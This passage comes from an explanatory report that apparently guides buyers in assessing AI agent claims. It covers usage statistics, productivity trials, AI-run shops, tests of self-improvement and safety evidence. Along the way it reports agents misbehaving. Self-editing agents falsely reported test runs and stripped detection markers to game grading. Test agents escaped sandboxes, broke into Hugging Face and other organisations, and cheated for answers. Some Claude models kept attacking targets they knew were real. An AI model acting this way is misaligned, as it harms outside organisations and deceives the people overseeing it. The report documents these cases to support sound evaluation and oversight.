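Interruption rates, like resolution rates, depend on the denominator. A later Anthropic study found about four turns per typical session and ten actions per turn. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and interruptions are independent across turns, they interrupt about 31% of sessions (1 − 0.91⁴) but 0.9% of actions.

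Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. A buyer should therefore count approvals and corrections separately.

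Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has not failed. In 19% of interruptions, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. In another 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Why a long run is hard to interpret

A 45-minute turn counts as a long autonomous run whether the agent spends it finding and repairing a difficult fault, doing slow but easy work such as converting thousands of files, or retrying a hopeless repair while the user is at lunch.

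Turn length can fall as agents improve, because a better model may finish the same job sooner. Turn length also depends on who is using the product. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled within about six weeks.

Success rates help to show whether a fall in interventions reflects skill or inattention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If interventions had fallen without any rise in success, the staff might have just stopped paying attention. The evidence for skill is imperfect, because Claude judged which sessions succeeded and the users worked for the vendor. A buyer can test for inattention more directly by planting a few wrong results and counting how many its staff catch.

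Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from other companies' products. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, but Anthropic's check of Claude's classifications found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Customers may also review an agent's work later, in software that Anthropic cannot see. Of the tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 100,000 tool calls a month would take about 800 irreversible actions.

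### What happens after a failure

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the work.

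The study's strict measure of success counts only "verified" successes, which need hard evidence such as passing tests, saved code that matches the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Its loose measure also counts partial successes and requires no such evidence.

| User's apparent expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

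A vendor could say that the same experienced users succeed about 30% of the time by a strict measure or about 90% by a loose one. The strict measure misses satisfied users who close the program without saying anything, and the loose one counts half-finished work as success.

Expertise also mattered in sessions that had problems such as errors, failed tests or user complaints. Novices reached a verified success in 4% of these sessions and experts in 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A vendor's results with expert customers may therefore not predict the results for a buyer whose staff are new to the work.

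The effect of expertise is less certain than these differences suggest. Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. It rated expertise partly by who corrected whom, so a session that went well could make the user look more expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code. It left out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of activity and the most relevant to a claim of full autonomy.

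### Teams that run agents in production

Surveys can cover products whose logs outsiders never see. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in pilot or full use.

Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The builders often chose this limit, giving up some capability for more control. People were the main check on quality for 74% of the agents. Instead of using formal benchmarks, 75% of teams compared versions in live use or asked experts. Many teams released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes would do less harm there and colleagues could watch it. Even in products for outside customers, an expert usually checked the agent's output.

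Model updates also caused problems. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because a newer model had broken an agent that depended on the old model's behavior. When a vendor promises automatic upgrades to the latest model, those upgrades may therefore be a risk as well as a benefit.

Pan and colleagues recruited people largely through professional networks and events on AI agents, so the sample may not represent the market. It also leaves out agents that companies tried and abandoned. Of the respondents who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human workers, 83% preferred the agent, but teams that preferred the alternative probably had no deployed agent to report. Even with a random sample of 86, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

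The ten-step figure also describes agents from 2025, many built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. As a follow-up, Pan and colleagues are auditing deployed systems directly, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### METR's trials and the feeling of speed

Neither logs nor surveys show how long the work would have taken without AI. METR, which produced the time-horizon estimates, ran a randomised trial to measure this between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. If the developers had decided for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on the tasks that suited it.

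Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, yet the developers thought it had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed AI had cut the time to 80. Each developer did a task only once, so nobody could compare its times with and without AI. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even at 2% the developers' impression would have been badly wrong.

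Models improved quickly after the trial began. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that a slowdown in early 2025 was plausible but "much much harder to believe now". METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

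METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

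For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI might halve the time for four of them. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds three of those four from the trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 7%. As the tools improve, people will withhold more tasks, so this kind of trial could miss much of the improvement.

TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save a lot of time. This supports the direction of the bias. Neither figure includes tasks that developers never submitted.

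METR has also tried cheaper methods. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used session records to estimate that seven METR technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR treats those figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, because people may use an agent for work they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates for engineers who use OpenAI's Codex.

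In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. It asked about both because a large gain in speed can add little value. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one. The median answer was that AI made workers three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

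| Period | METR's method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | Randomised trial, 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| From August 2025 | Randomised trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less time |
| From August 2025 | Randomised trial, 47 new developers | 4% less time |
| January 2026 | Session records of 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks given to Claude Code |
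| February–April 2026 | Survey of 349 technical workers | 3 times as fast; work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable |

The survey probably overstates the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

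METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it cannot say how much. Much stronger models have come out since, so a sceptic who cites the 19% slowdown as today's result is using outdated evidence. Users' impressions are not a reliable basis for a vendor's claims either, because they were off by 39 percentage points when METR checked them.

### Klarna's 700 workers

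Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its customer-service agent, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. It said the agent handled two-thirds of its service chats in an average of two minutes, compared with 11 before, and would improve that year's profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024).

In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality", according to Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas*. Klarna began testing a new group of human service staff, but Siemiatkowski said headlines about a reversal were wrong. In OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, he says that the agent was still handling 1.3 million requests a month, the work of about 800 people, while Klarna hired people for more demanding conversations. By November 2025, Klarna said the agent was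 doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

The concession doesn't disprove the claim about volume, because the agent could have handled most chats while giving some customers poor answers. The shorter conversations could reflect faster service, easier questions or customers who gave up.

The number of workers is also hard to check. If 800 people handled 1.3 million requests a month, each handled an average of 1,625. At 11 minutes each, those requests would take almost 300 hours, nearly twice a normal working month. The figures are consistent only if staff handled about two chats at once or spent much less than 11 minutes on an average request.

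The phrase "the work of 700 employees" also doesn't mean that Klarna dismissed 700 people. CX Foundation (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski now says nobody lost their job, because Klarna used fewer outside contractors and didn't replace people who left. Klarna has since deleted the 2024 press release.

### A shop without human decision-makers

Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The first version lost money and sold tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could see what it had paid for its stock, and Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

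People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and stepped in when the agent made bad decisions. The agent was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which American law forbids, until an employee objected. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that its agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

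Andon Labs later opened larger shops. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said agents were now running real businesses without human decision-makers. One of the shops was Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

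In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna made the recommendation after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess the worker. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. They had good reason to review it, since Andon Labs had promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone. But this means people took part in the decision, contrary to Petersson's description.

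An intervention rate could hide how important an intervention was. If Luna placed 500 stock orders alone and people stepped in only over the dismissal, the rate would be about 0.2%, even though the dismissal mattered far more than an order of greeting cards.

By September the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes local and technical press. One clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but said it was "almost like I'm running the store". The same month, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". The shop's losses are weak evidence about AI managers in general, because new shops often lose money, nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison, and stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 now exist.

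### Who chooses what to publish

Vendors choose which results from their logs to release. Anthropic has published some unflattering figures, such as the 15% verified success rate for novices, but outsiders cannot repeat its analysis on the same sessions. Privacy rules also prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions, so they rely on Claude to classify them. METR released the data from both of its trials, so TFD could reanalyse the second.

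Andon Labs has the records that would show how often people intervened in its shop. But when someone asked for a log of human and AI decisions, the reply in Luna's *On Running a Real Business* was a narrative with a few examples, such as orders for tinned seafood that no human had approved. These examples are too few to show what share of the decisions the agent made alone.

Customer case studies are even more selective. Suppose a vendor has 200 customers, of whom 20 doubled their output, 100 saw no change and 80 cancelled. The vendor can still fill its website with 20 true success stories. Customers whose projects failed have little reason to take part, and a story written in the first months of use may miss problems that appear later. The customer may also want to impress others, such as investors. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public when it promoted its agent. A buyer can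 reduce the bias by asking for the results of every customer who started in a given quarter, including those who left.

### Where use and tests disagree

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours in METR's tests, but in Claude Code only one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, but still concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them.

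Part of the gap arises because METR measures the time a person would need, while Anthropic measures the time Claude takes. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains about five hours of human work. But the median turn of 45 seconds would contain only about five minutes of human work, so most turns are still far shorter than the test result suggests Claude could handle.

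Users may have good reasons to keep turns short. Some may have small jobs. Few would accept a 50% chance of failure, and the same model's 80% horizon was only 49 minutes. Anthropic describes these users as too cautious, but it also sells the product they use and opposes rules that would require people to approve every action. Its argument may be right, but turn lengths alone are not enough evidence for it.

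Everyday use is in some ways easier for an agent than a test, because a user can supply a missing file or correct a misunderstanding in seconds. People also learn which jobs to give an agent and which to do themselves.

Everyday use is harder than testing in other ways. Luna lost a policy over months, much longer than most tests last. Lichtenberg reports that when about 25 *Fortune* journalists sent orders to another Andon Labs agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the deadline. A test that gave it one order at a time would probably not have revealed the problem.

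An agent can also pass a test without saving its user any time, because someone has to explain the job, wait for the result, check it and fix the mistakes. Most task tests don't measure that time, but METR's first trial did.

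## Before-and-after tests of self-improvement

An agent that completes more tasks in December than in September has improved, but it may not have improved itself. The vendor may have installed a better model, or the buyer's staff may have written clearer instructions. Before paying for an agent that learns, a buyer needs to find out what changed and who or what changed it.

### Four things sold as self-improvement

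| What happens | What has to change | Where a buyer could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains or replaces the model | The model's weights, the numbers that training sets | Model version in the logs, release notes |
| The agent stores notes on past cases | Text that the scaffold saves and later shows to the model | The memory store, with dated entries |
| The agent rewrites its own prompts or code | The scaffold | A change history that names the author of each edit |
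| AI speeds up the research behind the next model | The developer's pace of work | Nowhere in the product until a new model arrives |

A retrained model usually reaches every customer at once, including new ones, so its gains don't depend on how long the agent has worked for a particular buyer. Gains from notes and code the agent writes itself can depend on that time. For example, if a shop's agent records that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, it may handle the next complaint about that courier better.

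Storing notes does not by itself improve an agent. Luna, Andon Labs' shop agent, lost track of its own attendance policy. A wrong note can also make an agent worse, for example if it records one manager's exception as a general rule. A vendor that shows a buyer 10,000 stored "learnings" has therefore proved only that the agent saves notes. Air AI claimed that its telephone agent kept learning without help. Buyers could have assessed that claim more easily if they had been able to inspect the agent's stored notes and test it with and without them.

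### The frozen-copy test

A buyer can measure learning by comparing an agent that has worked for some time with a copy that hasn't:

1. Save a complete copy of the agent, including the model version, scaffold, instructions, tools, settings and notes.
2. Let the other copy work for three months with its learning features switched on.
3. During those months, send a random sample of cases to staff instead of the agent, and record the correct outcomes. These become the test tasks.
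4. Run both copies on the test tasks several times, in the same week. Restore each copy to its starting state after every task, so that it can't learn from the test itself.

Whoever grades the results shouldn't know which copy produced them. Repeated runs matter because an agent may learn to succeed more consistently, which would raise pass^k more than the average success rate.

Testing both copies at the end also keeps easier work from looking like improvement, as it can in a simple before-and-after comparison. A shop's agent will probably resolve more tickets in a quiet February than in the week before Christmas, even if it has learned nothing.

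A model update by the vendor is one of four other things that could still produce a false result. The buyer can ask the vendor to keep both copies on the same model, or to run both on the new one if the old one is no longer available.

Memorised answers can also raise the second score. If the working copy has already handled a test case, or a near-identical one, it may repeat the stored answer. That has some value in a job where the same requests come back every week, but it isn't evidence that the agent can handle anything new. The buyer can search the notes for the test cases and score unfamiliar kinds of case separately.

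The working copy may also use more computing time, because it reads its notes before each task and perhaps makes more attempts. Both copies should have the same spending limit, and the buyer should compare cost per task as well as success rate.

Finally, staff may have caused the improvement by correcting the agent, adding help pages or rewriting its instructions. If the shop changes its refund policy in October, both copies of the agent need the new policy before the test. If employees spend 40 hours a month correcting the agent's notes, the agent's price should include the cost of those hours.

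### A rise from 70% to 78%

In an invented example, a vendor tells a shop that its agent "learns from every ticket". The agent resolves 70% of 500 test tickets in September and 78% of 500 new ones in December, and the vendor attributes the increase to learning.

The shop's logs show that the vendor changed the model in October. The shop saved a copy of the agent in September, and the vendor still offers the old model, so the shop can run every combination on the December tickets:

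| | September notes | December notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 71% |
| New model | 78% | 78% |

The new model adds eight points with the September notes and seven with the December notes. The three months of additional notes add one point on the old model and nothing on the new one. With 500 tickets, chance alone can produce a difference of five or six points between two single runs, so the one-point gain is no evidence of learning. With 100 tickets, chance could produce a difference of about 12 points, and the shop couldn't be sure that the model update helped. Running the same tickets several times reduces the effect of chance somewhat.

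If the vendor had withdrawn the old model, the bottom row alone would still have shown that the notes added nothing.

The shop's agent is better than it was in September, but a rival product on the same new model may have improved just as much. The shop has no reason to pay extra for the memory feature or to expect another eight-point gain by March.

### Systems that learned from memory or rewrote their code

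Some agents have passed parts of this test in published experiments. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) let a GPT-4 web-browsing agent turn tasks it appeared to have completed into reusable routines, such as the steps for finding a place on a map. The agent completed 35.5% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, while a comparison agent completed 23.5%.

Many WebArena tasks are variations on a shared template, so a routine learned from one could almost solve another. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested tasks from different templates, and the agent still led. On a second benchmark, it beat the comparison agents by 8.9 to 14 percentage points when the tasks, websites or subject areas were new. These results are decent evidence of transfer, but the tests used GPT-4, which is now very old, and a much stronger model may need such routines less.

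An agent can also improve by editing its scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrote its own code over 80 rounds while its model stayed fixed. The researchers kept an archive of versions, tested each new one on programming tasks, and let promising versions produce further ones. The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test covering several programming languages.

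Because the model was frozen, a model update can't explain the gains. Versions of the experiment without the archive, or without an improving editor, did worse. The improved agent also kept an advantage when the researchers swapped in other models or gave it tasks in other programming languages. But the versions had competed on tasks from the same benchmarks that supplied the headline scores, which favours versions that happen to suit those tasks. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. All the transfer tests involved programming, so an office agent would need its own test.

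The experiment also showed why a learning agent should not be able to edit its own grading program. Some versions falsely reported that they had run tests. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false reports.

### ResearchGym

Improving an AI system usually takes research, which means thinking of a method, building it and testing whether it works. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether agents could do this. They took five AI papers from leading 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method, but kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods the paper had tried to beat. The agent then had to invent a method that beat the older ones.

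The main agent, built on GPT-5, made three attempts at each paper, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per attempt. It beat the strongest older method in 1 of 15 complete runs and finished 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks on average.

In the successful run, the agent worked on a method for explaining predictions about data that change over time. Its overall gain of 11.5% is an average of two measures. It scored 31% above the older method on the first and 8% below it on the second. On the first measure, it also beat the human researchers' solution by a wide margin.

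Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each paper another 12 hours and $10, but this didn't help, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. In other trials, they told the agent the main idea of the missing method, but it still failed to beat the older methods. This suggests that it had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them. In one of these trials, the component meant to generate training data never produced any.

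The paper dates from February 2026, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, showed a similar gap between their best and typical results. By April 2026 the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was more than seven times GPT-5's, so GPT-5's success rate of 1 in 15 is a poor guide to what the best agents can do in research now. The rate is imprecise even for GPT-5, because one success in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 32%.

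ResearchGym did not test self-improvement, because GPT-5 stayed the same throughout and a better method for explaining predictions would not have made the agent more capable. Its controls are still useful for a frozen-copy test. The researchers chose papers that the models had probably not seen in training, limited web searches to material that predated the papers, and blocked 160 web addresses that might contain the answers. They also had a second agent inspect the logs for cheating, after checking that it could catch cheats they had planted.

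### How much AI speeds up AI research

Agents now contribute to the work of the companies that build them. The evidence on how much comes mainly from those companies' own records.

In November 2026 OpenAI published part of its record of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which is a measure of how badly they predict text they haven't seen:

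log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier text)

A token is a word or part of a word, N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The 13 models all predicted the same body of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

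The ratio is less certain than the change itself. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

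These figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This fits the timing well but doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

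Pretraining loss also doesn't measure everything a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll reports that two indexes of general capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, an ability that counts toward the indexes but not the loss.

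METR had more direct evidence about Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR's team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, examined internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The doubling is uncertain because different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

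Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

The 80% share is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, suggests that the speedup may have come from training models to reason at length, which OpenAI benefited from earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also linked an earlier acceleration to reasoning models.

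Output counts can mislead here too. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argued that this implied a more than twofold speedup for individual researchers, which is substantial but far from eightfold.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied heavily on METR's assessment when it shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted the estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. That is close to the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation with the lower estimate of 1.4 gives about 1.3.

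All the forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They used several methods, including a straight-line extension of recent progress, employees' reports of their own speedups, and a model of how automation feeds back into research. Most results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

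The methods give fairly similar results, but they are not independent because several start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. Lifland and colleagues warn that self-reports may be too optimistic and that their quickly written analysis may contain errors. Naam found that in OpenAI's data on its internal work, the length of task that agents could complete at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts implied. AI is very probably speeding up research at the leading labs, but the size of the effect and the dates predicted from it are much less certain.

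### Faster research is not learning on the job

These findings don't support a vendor's claim that its own agent improves with experience. If METR's central estimate is right and Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a company that sells a customer-service agent built on Claude will get better models sooner, and so will its competitors. But the agent's notes, prompts and code could still be the same as on the day the buyer installed it.

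In the shop's table, faster research would raise the scores in the bottom row. A vendor whose agent learns from the shop's tickets should be able to show a higher score in the right column than in the left, with the same model in both.

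## Evidence for claims that an agent is safe

A buyer can estimate how often an agent succeeds from a few hundred tasks, because failures are common enough to count. Serious safety failures are much rarer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs for cases where a Claude model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test and broken into a real organisation's systems. The company found six, or about one run in 23,500. Someone who had watched 1,000 of those runs would probably have seen none of them.

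A vendor's claim that an agent is safe is incomplete unless it states the agent's permissions, because the harm from a failure depends on them. If a hostile email tricks a shop's agent into paying a refund, the shop loses at most $50 when that is the agent's refund limit, but could lose far more when there is no limit.

Suppose the shop sends its agent 500 messages containing hidden hostile instructions, and the agent obeys none of them. The shop still can't rule out that the agent would obey one such message in 1,000, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until the agent obeys it.

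### What the documents cover

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. The card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, includes two benchmarks of how well the model finds or exploits flaws in software. Anthropic runs tests like these without the safeguards it puts on public models, to measure what the model itself can do. The results help a developer decide how strong the safeguards need to be, but a buyer also needs evidence that the safeguards work.

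The buyer's agent has a scaffold, tools and credentials that the model's developer may never have seen. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, applies to providers of models with "systemic risk" and not to AI systems. A company that builds a sales agent on another firm's model can therefore point to that firm's safety work without having done any of its own.

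The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covers 30 deployed agents rather than models, with eight safety entries for each agent. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for an average of 4.5 of those eight entries. Some developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, so the gaps don't prove that an agent is unsafe. But a buyer can't rely on an unpublished test unless the vendor shows it to them.

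Outside testing reduces the risk that a developer overlooks or plays down its own model's faults, but it doesn't guarantee a sound test. The six runs that Anthropic found all involved a test environment from Irregular, an outside firm that helps it evaluate models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported an incident from its own testing on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

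Vendors often show buyers security certificates as well. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality, and the longer version covers whether those controls worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. These documents are useful evidence about who can read a customer's data or whether the company reviews its risks. None of them sets a pass mark for an agent's behaviour, so a vendor could hold all three and still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email. A certificate may also cover only some of the vendor's products, which the buyer can check in the certificate's statement of scope.

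Incident reports cover failures that tests missed, but only if someone noticed the failure and made it public. The count also depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Anthropic counted three in its review, treating four runs that affected the same organisation as one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has listed 44 cases of leading companies' agents faking results, escaping from tests or doing things their users didn't want. In September, Axios reported that companies and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents. Brinsa (2026) adds in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm, many were failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

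Public databases can help a buyer find incidents, but the entries need checking. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is AI-generated, and the page has a warning not to treat it as the organisation's official view. A vendor may have no entries because its agents are safe, or because it has few customers, monitors its agents poorly or doesn't disclose incidents.

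### Sealed tests that were not sealed

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had reduced the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could attack computer systems, and relied on isolation to keep the tests harmless.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What those in charge believed | The agents could not reach the internet or contact agents working on other tasks | The test machines had no internet access |
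| What was true | Agents had found ways around both restrictions | The machines were connected to the internet |
| Earliest known problem | Messages between agents on 12 May, internet access on 26 May | April |
| How the company found out | A security alert on 19 July | A review of old test records on 23 and 24 July |
| Outside systems affected | Hugging Face and an application on a cloud platform, Modal | Three organisations |
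| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find answers to their test. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board, divided up the work and eventually ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers. Many were stuck on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198.

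Most of the agents had already found an answer by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't, so a cheating run could have counted as a success. A safety test can therefore cause harm and also give a wrong score.

The agents had internet access for 54 days before an alert exposed them. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways out.

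Anthropic's models didn't have to break out to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic's instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Nobody noticed for about three months, and Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusions either.

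The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but continued, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, reasoned that it was not, and published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

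Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" ("harness" is another word for scaffold). That fairly describes how the models got online, since someone had left the connection open. It fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because the model continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company.

For a buyer, these events are weak evidence about ordinary products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and few customer-service agents are instructed to break into computers. The events give much stronger reason to doubt claims such as "our agents run in an isolated environment", because both companies had expert staff and good reason to check, yet were wrong for weeks or months. Any system card that Anthropic published between April and late July also omitted these incidents,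 because the company didn't yet know of them. A vendor who promises isolation should be able to say when someone last tested it by trying to get out, and who reads the logs.

### Regulators ask for the records

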